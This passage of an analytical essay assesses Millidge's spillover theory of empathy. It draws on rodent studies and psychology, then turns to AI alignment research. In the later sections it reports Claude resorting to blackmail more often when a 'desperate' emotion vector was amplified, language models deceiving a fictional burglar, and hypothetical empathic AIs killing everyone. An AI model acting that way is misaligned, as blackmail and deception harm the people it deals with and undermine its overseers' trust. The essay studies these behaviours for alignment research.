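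For evidence from people, Millidge relies on a study by Levy, Goldstein and colleagues (2016), *Adolescents growing up amidst intractable conflict attenuate brain response to pain*. They used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, while Jewish-Israeli and Arab-Palestinian adolescents saw people from both groups in pain. The somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, responded automatically to everyone's pain. A later response was stronger only for pain in the adolescents' own group.

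Millidge interprets this as basic empathy followed by learned suppression towards the outgroup. The later difference could also be an extra response to one's own group. Learning does have some influence. *Dialogue intervention for youth amidst intractable conflict attenuates neural prejudice response* (2022) compared 22 adolescents in a dialogue programme with 23 controls and found that the programme reduced the bias. But the adolescents in the programme may have learned whom to treat as a friend, which Byrnes's innate friend-or-enemy setting allows for.

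Weak spillover alone can't explain schadenfreude, or pleasure at a rival's pain, because in the toy example the value of your meal could shrink towards zero but never become negative. Millidge therefore adds a learned "meta-reward model" in the cortex that can edit the original reward model's predictions, and he allows that evolution may have supplied further ways to suppress empathy. These additions could explain schadenfreude, but they also let his hypothesis accommodate almost any pattern of favouritism, so such patterns are poor evidence for it.

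### Inherited circuits for care

The newest rodent studies give more support to evolved mechanisms and raise problems for Millidge's account of which brain regions are involved. Ruzal and colleagues found no increase in activity over baseline in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the basal ganglia that receives dopamine, when rats could help without gaining company. When they suppressed the accumbens, the rats still helped but were less affectionate. However, activity in the outer part of the accumbens did correlate with helping, and other parts of the basal ganglia might contain the reward model Millidge proposes.

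Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, traced a more specific circuit. They injected a painful component of bee venom into the back of a mouse's neck, where it could not lick itself. Its cagemates groomed it and licked the injury. This care depended on neurons in the hypothalamus that release the hormone vasopressin into the amygdala, which signals to the ventral tegmental area. Destroying the vasopressin-sensitive neurons in the amygdala reduced the care, and activating them with light made mice groom even healthy cagemates.

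Both of Millidge's systems appear in this circuit, but they work in series. The amygdala responds to the other mouse's distress, and its signal then drives the reward system. This is closer to Byrnes's account, in which the generalization from self to other happens before the reward signal. Mice without the vasopressin receptor shared less of the other's stress and avoided the suffering mouse. *A vasopressin gate transforms social distress into caregiving* (2026), a commentary, notes that sharing distress does not by itself lead an animal to help, because the animal can run away instead.

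Geng and colleagues describe the circuit as a product of evolution. Their experiments show that mice need it to give care, but they don't show how the amygdala comes to recognize another's pain. A learned predictor could still handle that recognition within evolved wiring.

Parental care is a likely source of the wiring. A study by Fangmiao Sun, Weizhe Hong and colleagues, announced by UCLA Health in 2026, found that the circuits mice use to care for their young also drive them to comfort distressed adults. Buchanan and Preston's account of helping would predict this result.

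Spillover has particular difficulty explaining why an animal would help another that shows no pain, fear or other feeling. Sun, Wu and Hong (2025), in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, found that mice groom the faces and mouths of unresponsive mice, which then recover sooner. According to the newspaper Ara, the mice did not do this when the other was only asleep. The helper has probably never experienced anything like being unconscious that its reward model could generalize from. Its own alarm may still matter, since one researcher on a related study told PsyPost that stress in the awake mouse seems to be the main motive.

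### Heyes: empathy learned from shared experience

Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, also denies that a special mechanism evolved for feeling what others feel, but she proposes a different kind of learning. In *Empathy is not in our genes*, Heyes (2018) distinguishes an automatic process, through which we catch others' feelings, from a controlled process, through which we interpret those feelings and decide what to do. She argues that animals acquire the automatic process by association, when they feel an emotion while perceiving its outward signs.

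A crying baby hears crying while it feels distress, so it can learn to link the two alone. It can't see its own face, so it needs other people's help to learn what a wince means. Caregivers help by imitating the baby's expressions. In studies that Heyes cites, babies and caregivers matched each other's behaviour about once a minute when face to face, and in 79% of cases the caregiver copied the baby. Later in life, people who react to the same event together, such as fans at a football match, see their own feelings on each other's faces.

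Contagious crying in newborns may be learned, though it is often taken as proof of innate empathy. Heyes points out that newborns cry more when they hear other newborns cry than when they hear older babies, and perhaps most when they hear recordings of themselves, although one study found the opposite for a baby's own cries. The pattern Heyes describes makes sense if each baby has learned from hearing itself cry.

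Millidge's hypothesis requires only that another's state resemble one's own in the world model. The two states need never occur together, because situations with similar causes and effects could be encoded similarly. In Heyes's account, a feeling and its outward sign must occur together but need not otherwise be alike. She cites a 1982 experiment in which people repeatedly felt pleasure while seeing somebody in distress. After only 16 trials, their automatic responses had become indifferent or even "sadistic".

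Heyes's mechanism also offers an answer to the prediction-error objection. If another person's fear coincides with my own on a fifth of occasions, a simple learner would settle at about a fifth of the full response and stay there, because the prediction is accurate on average. But this explains only resonance, and in her model the controlled process can use the shared feeling to help the other person or to hurt them, so a motive to help must come from elsewhere.

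### Observations that would separate the accounts

Many of the findings above fit all three accounts. The following experiments would do more to separate them.

| Experiment | Millidge's spillover | Heyes's association | Byrnes's innate circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rat feels pain but has never perceived outward signs of pain while feeling it, then sees another rat hurt | Responds, if its world model codes the two alike | Does not respond | Responds, if its innate detectors recognize the other as a rat |
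| A rat must watch another in pain hundreds of times, with no consequences for itself | Response and motive to help fade | Response fades | Motive to help persists, unless the rat learns to look away |

In the first experiment, the researchers would have to mask the rat's own cries and prevent it from learning the link from companions. In the second, they would have to force the rat to keep watching, because if it can avoid the sight, it will miss the correction.

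### Psychopathy as a faulty reward model

If empathy comes from the same reward model that guides ordinary choices, people who lack it should have other problems too. Millidge argues that psychopaths do, pointing to blunted emotion, poor self-control, reckless risk-taking and difficulty learning from punishment. He therefore rejects the popular image of psychopaths as normal apart from their lack of empathy. He connects their other problems with an underactive amygdala and abnormal connections to the ventral tegmental area. In his view, psychopaths lack empathy because their reward models generalize badly.

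This is in tension with his comparison between psychopaths and AIXI, which is indifferent to others because it knows exactly what it values. Indifference could then come from a reward model that is either too poor or too accurate. The combination of symptoms is also weak evidence for the hypothesis, since damage to the amygdala could impair both ordinary learning and an evolved circuit for empathy.

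Rodent studies suggest that an animal can lose its concern for others while the rest of its learning stays intact, which would be more telling evidence. In the lever experiment by Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues, the rats that kept shocking their neighbours changed levers for extra food as readily as the rats that stopped. Suppressing the anterior cingulate cortex made rats less likely to spare the neighbour and had no clear effect on their switching for food, though only 13 rats took the food test. Geng and colleagues found that mice without vasopressin receptors gave less care but had normal sociability, anxiety and sensitivity to pain.

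None of these tests measured how well the animals learned from their own punishment, although Millidge emphasizes a deficit in that learning. The rats that later spared their neighbours had frozen somewhat more during their own shocks, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In people, his interpretation would be in doubt if many callous individuals learned normally from their own rewards and punishments.

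## Evidence from artificial agents, and what it means for AI alignment

Artificial agents can test the hypothesis in a way that animals cannot, because they have no evolved instincts and their designers choose their rewards. The closest published experiments each leave out part of the set-up Millidge describes, and in most of them the designers build in the concern for others.

### What Millidge hopes for

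In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge suggests that an advanced AI with a learned reward model may come to care about human experience to some degree, but only if it represents what happens to humans similarly to what happens to itself. He thinks such an AI would be unlikely to wipe people out to make a few more paperclips, even if they had lost control of it. He doesn't call this a guarantee, since humans still wage war even though most of them have empathy.

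Millidge is hopeful because developers will train an AI system almost entirely on human text, in environments that humans made and on goals that matter to humans, so it should understand human experience well. He is doubtful because a system that runs across a data centre and acts through the internet has a very different body and situation from an animal with two legs and a brain that nobody can copy.

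A commenter pressed this doubt, arguing that people empathize easily with pain because they have felt it, but an AI shares neither our physiology nor our evolutionary history. Without that "common currency", the commenter suggested, an AI might do better with separate circuits for modelling humans and itself. Millidge agreed that much depends on how the AI conceives of itself, which depends on how its training data portray AI systems and how developers train it.

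Even if an agent represented itself and others similarly, it could extend to others only the values it had learned from its own rewards. An AI rewarded when its code passes tests might at first place some value on another agent's code passing tests, but it would have learned nothing about hunger being bad that it could extend to a hungry person.

Millidge proposes that developers choose the reward model's architecture or training data so that it generalizes to human experiences, or edit the latent space to bring humans within its range. They could also present test stimuli during training to measure how much empathy the system has and for whom. The first proposal can easily turn into rewarding concern for others directly. In the toy example of eating, the obvious way to make the model value your meals is to add "you eat" to the training data with a reward of 10, and that would work.

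### Simulated agents that can share food

The clearest experiment on selfish agents is in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025). Yoshida and Man used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial, error and reward, to train agents to keep their own energy at a healthy level. In the simplest version, one agent has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a partner who has none. Each agent's energy is high or low, and high energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

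The reward is proportional to the fall in a quantity called drive, which is about 0.05 when the agent's energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. A hungry agent therefore reduces its drive by about 2.94 when it eats, but feeding its partner does not reduce its drive at all. Agents with this reward rarely shared, and those that could also observe the partner's energy did no better.

Agents began sharing food when Yoshida and Man added half the partner's drive to the agent's own, so that feeding a hungry partner reduced the total by about 1.47. Agents that could see the partner's energy passed food more selectively than those that couldn't, which passed it indiscriminately. The same pattern held when the agents had to carry food along a corridor or across an open field. Yoshida and Man built in the prosocial motivation by making the partner's welfare part of the primary reward.

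These agents could hardly have shown spillover. The partner's energy entered the network through a separate input with its own weights, so an agent that learned its own low energy was bad learned almost nothing about its partner's. This is close to the fully self-centred world model that Millidge thinks natural learners will avoid. The network also wasn't trained to predict its surroundings, which should push a learner towards shared codes. The partner's hunger varied from the start without affecting the selfish agent's reward, so training would have immediately corrected any initial spillover. Yoshida and Man measured how long both agents survived, which would probably not reveal a brief early tendency to share. Their result therefore supports Millidge's distinction between understanding others and caring about them, but it barely tests his explanation of caring.

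A further experiment did include generalization from self to other. Each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The agent with the food learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to its partner. When the decoded state merely served as an observation, the pair survived for about 340 steps in the corridor. When it also entered the reward, they survived for between 2,100 and 2,800. (Even an untrained decoder gave over 1,100 steps when it fed into the reward, which Yoshida and Man could not fully explain.)

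This arrangement resembles Byrnes's proposed circuit more than Millidge's hypothesis. The decoder learns only from the agent's own states, so its errors about the partner's state are never corrected, and its output becomes part of the primary reward. The experiment shows that such a design can sustain helping, but not that a learner would arrive at the design on its own.

### Mirror patterns in a small network

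In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for the shared units that Millidge predicts. The networks chose moves for Frog in a simple two-player game with Toad. A player without energy got stuck, and the game advanced only when both players moved, so helping Toad also helped Frog. Wyrick trained 50 network configurations on about six million game positions, each labelled with a roughly optimal move.

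Some units responded to distress in either player. In one network, a unit's average activity rose from 0.003 to 0.054 when Frog was in distress and to 0.039 when Toad was. But the game used the same number to mark either player's distress, which made a shared code easy to learn. Helping was also built into the labels as one of the four moves.

In this network, the units that responded to both players fed mainly into a pathway that made Frog leap ahead, which Wyrick interprets as self-preservation. The most direct pathway to helping relied on units that distinguished Toad's distress from Frog's, and a third pathway combined both kinds of unit. A shared code for distress can therefore lead an agent to protect itself, and an agent may need to distinguish itself from others to help them.

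Wyrick also found that the mirror pattern peaked early in training and then declined as the network's choices improved. This resembles the fading that Byrnes predicts, although these networks learned from labelled moves and had no reward model.

### Emotion concepts in language models

Language models have large world models, but they learn them differently from Millidge's agent. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of human writing. Representing frustration helps the model predict what a frustrated customer will write. But the model never eats or gets hurt, so it has no primary reward of its own to extend to anyone else. It learns its representations of feelings from text about other people. If it later applies them to itself, it generalizes from others to itself, the reverse of what Millidge describes.

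Later training often does use a learned reward model, typically one that predicts which answers human raters will prefer. Those preferences have no necessary connection with what is good or bad for the language model. When a chatbot answers a grieving user kindly, its training on kind human writing and on raters' preferences explains the behaviour without any spillover.

Researchers can still use language models to test whether self and other are represented with the same codes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, then averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion to get a vector for that emotion. These vectors also responded to users' situations. The sadness vector activated when a user's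 dog had died, and changing only the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking changed the vectors' activation.

The same vectors affected Claude's own preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between two activities at a time and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Artificially activating the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and activating the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

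Claude uses representations drawn from fictional characters both for other people's emotions and for those it acts out. These representations follow whichever emotion matters at that point in the text and aren't permanently tied to any one speaker. The model can refer back to earlier points to keep track of who felt what. Sofroniew and colleagues also identified other kinds of emotion-related representations, so the sharing may be incomplete. Nobody trained Claude specifically to share these representations, which makes this the best evidence from an artificial system for the first half of Millidge's argument.

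The second half, that value spreads from the agent's own experiences to other people's, remains untested here. A shared emotion can also produce harmful behaviour, and a model that acts out of desperation isn't necessarily trying to relieve anyone else's. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a test in which Claude could resort to blackmail in a simulated company. Strengthening the "desperate" vector while suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and doing the opposite reduced it to zero.

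Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude represents emotional concepts without having functional emotions. Fear in an animal narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes what the animal is motivated to do, and they think the study shows no comparable reorganization in Claude. The steering results do show that the concepts affect Claude's choices, but a shift in stated preferences is far from enough to show a lasting motive to help.

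A smaller study shows how hard such a motive is to measure. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) used the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to identify which of ten emotions a text expressed. They were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a method that used only the words. Average similarity to the user's emotion fell from 0.239 for the user's own message to 0.125 for the model's reply. The drop was largest for fury, while similarity rose for gratitude. But a good reply to a furious person is often calm, so emotional matching is a poor measure of concern.

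### Training the overlap in

If similar codes don't arise by default, developers can try to produce them, as Millidge suggested when he wrote of editing the latent space. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) did this to reduce deception in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. Their test scenario puts a language model in a house with a burglar called Bob, where both are trying to steal an expensive object. The model is told which room the object is in, but Bob isn't, and he asks the model where to look. Pointing him to the room with a cheap object counts as deception.

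They then trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. In one prompt, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The training made the model's internal activity more similar in the two cases. "Treasure Hunt" and "Escape Room" are new stories that offer a similar chance to mislead Bob.

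| Model (billions of parameters) | Deceptive answers, burglar test | Treasure Hunt | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7) | 73.6% → 17.3% | 100% → 99.7% | 98.8% → 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 100% → 9.4% | 100% → 0% | 98.8% → 6.6% |
| CalmeRys (78) | 100% → 2.7% | 99.6% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training transferred well to the new stories in the two larger models, though it slightly lowered scores on a general test of ability. An earlier workshop version by Carauleanu and colleagues reported a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% in the Mistral model, with little transfer to Escape Room.

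The researchers built the overlap in, using prompts that closely resembled the test. The workshop version trained the model's outputs directly, which amounts to teaching it to tell Bob whatever it would tell itself. A model that does this will answer honestly in this test whether or not it gives any weight to Bob's interests. Bob is a burglar in the test story, so concern for people in general would hardly favour helping him. In Gemma, one measure of overlap did not change while deception fell by 90 percentage points, although a second measure, taken in other layers, showed more overlap.

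Byrnes objects that a useful AI must distinguish between self and other when it acts, and he thinks this problem defeats the proposal. Someone who asks an AI for a sandwich wants it to make one for them, not for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues checked that their models could still say where Bob believed an object to be when his belief differed from the model's own. Two of the models stayed at 100% accuracy and the largest fell to 95.2%. This shows that the training had not merged the two perspectives completely, but the test did not cover Byrnes's objection, which concerns whose wants the AI acts on. Developers would need to remove the distinction where it supports deception and keep it where it helps the AI serve users, and a method that only makes the representations of self and other more similar doesn't specify where to stop.

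The paper's second experiment shows more clearly that overlap is not the same as concern. A blue agent knew where the goal was, a red agent followed it, and blue earned a reward for luring red to a decoy. Carauleanu and colleagues describe the "self" case as blue's activity when red was out of range, and the "other" case as its activity when red was nearby. Training for overlap therefore taught blue to behave as though red were absent. Blue then acted much more like an agent with no incentive to deceive. Its behaviour improved because it paid less attention to red, which is nearly the opposite of empathy.

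The reward for deception stayed in place throughout this training, so overlap can evidently persist despite a contrary reward while developers keep reinforcing the overlap. This experiment doesn't show whether it would persist once they stopped, which is the question the prediction-error objection raises.

### Would an empathic AI be safe?

Even reliable sharing of feelings could lead to bad outcomes, and Byrnes described several to Carauleanu. An AI that suffers when it sees people suffer might painlessly kill everyone, or learn to direct its attention elsewhere. It might also prefer to empathize with very happy imaginary friends, and get rid of humans to do so. A commenter on Millidge's post made a milder version of the point about attention. Watching how the meat is produced would put the commenter off hamburgers, but people who like hamburgers don't go looking for that experience.

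Carauleanu replied that an AI which wants to preserve itself would, through the overlap, also want to preserve others, and would want any successor it built to do the same. But he accepted that this works only if nothing overrides those incentives, and that his account had been too simple. Byrnes answered that the bad outcomes he had described needed no competing incentive, because they followed from the overlap itself. Byrnes has the stronger argument, because wanting another's distress to end doesn't determine how an AI would end it, and most of what we want from an AI depends on how it does so.

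Spillover may also lead an AI to compete with people. An agent that picks up your taste for chocolate may compete with you for the only bar, and an AI that picked up human tastes for money or influence would likewise compete with people for them. When a commenter raised this problem, Millidge did not address the conflict. He said only that such confusions become rarer the more the two agents differ, which would also weaken the helpful kind of spillover.

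Another critic thought empathy was too imprecise a proxy for what we care about and would almost certainly fail once a powerful system optimized for it. The critic guessed that in most futures where humanity flourishes, empathy in AI will have contributed almost nothing. Millidge largely conceded the weakness. He had already agreed that strong optimization would probably eliminate the effect, and he said that almost any proxy would fail under enough optimization. But he claims that spillover gives developers a "natural hook", a weak initial value on others that they can strengthen through training. He wrote that most of the work would be in making that value robust.

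This reply makes the hypothesis less important for alignment. If developers know how to reward concern for humans reliably, spillover gives them only a head start. If they don't, strengthening the initial signal will also strengthen any flaws in it.

### Limiting optimization

Millidge's other answer is that developers must limit how hard an AI optimizes. He listed ten ways, including short time horizons, penalties for using energy or computation, randomized actions, goals that the AI can satisfy without maximizing anything, and penalties for departing from human behaviour. The critic doubted that anyone could measure optimization pressure, and suspected that limiting it would be about as hard as alignment. Millidge thought a rough measure would be enough, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. If Q(x) is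 the chance of outcome x without the AI's influence and P(x) is the chance with it, the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

Quantilization, the first item on his list, shows how this could help. For example, an AI could rank the plans a person might choose by predicted value, then pick at random from the best tenth. It would be ten times as likely as the person to choose any given plan in that tenth, which gives a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. If a person would choose a disastrous plan once in a million times, the AI would choose it at most once in 100,000. An AI that always takes the top-ranked plan has no such limit, and will choose the disaster every time if its reward model wrongly ranks it first.

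Such limits make an imprecise value safer to act on. They do less to prevent the loss of spillover, because an AI that plans very cautiously can still learn that your meals bring it no reward. A penalty for departing from an earlier version of the system could preserve some spillover, but it would also hold back other learning. Millidge recognized that all these measures reduce capability. He suspected that we could accept the loss, at least at first, because the behaviour we most want to prevent, such as planning to tile the universe with paperclips over billions of years, is of little use to anyone.

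### Millidge's later views

In an April 2023 essay on human values, two months after the empathy post, Millidge put more weight on language and culture. He argued that human values are mainly concepts people absorb through language, and that they connect only loosely to innate drives. Rewards help tie these concepts to behaviour, but so does imitating what others do and approve of. This suggests a more promising route to kindness in language models than spillover, because these models learn from human language and can imitate kindness without innate drives such as hunger.

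Millidge also suggested that intelligent people tend to rely more on explicit planning, and that many people want to use it to control their habits. He thought the same might happen in advanced AI. A system that acts kindly out of habit or because of an overgeneralized value might then notice the tendency and decide to drop it.

If kindness comes mainly from selection for cooperation, as Millidge suggested in his December 2025 talk, then how an AI's reward model generalizes matters less than whether AI systems that cooperate with people do better than those that don't. An AI might gain little from cooperating with the people who would most need it to care, because they have nothing to offer it.
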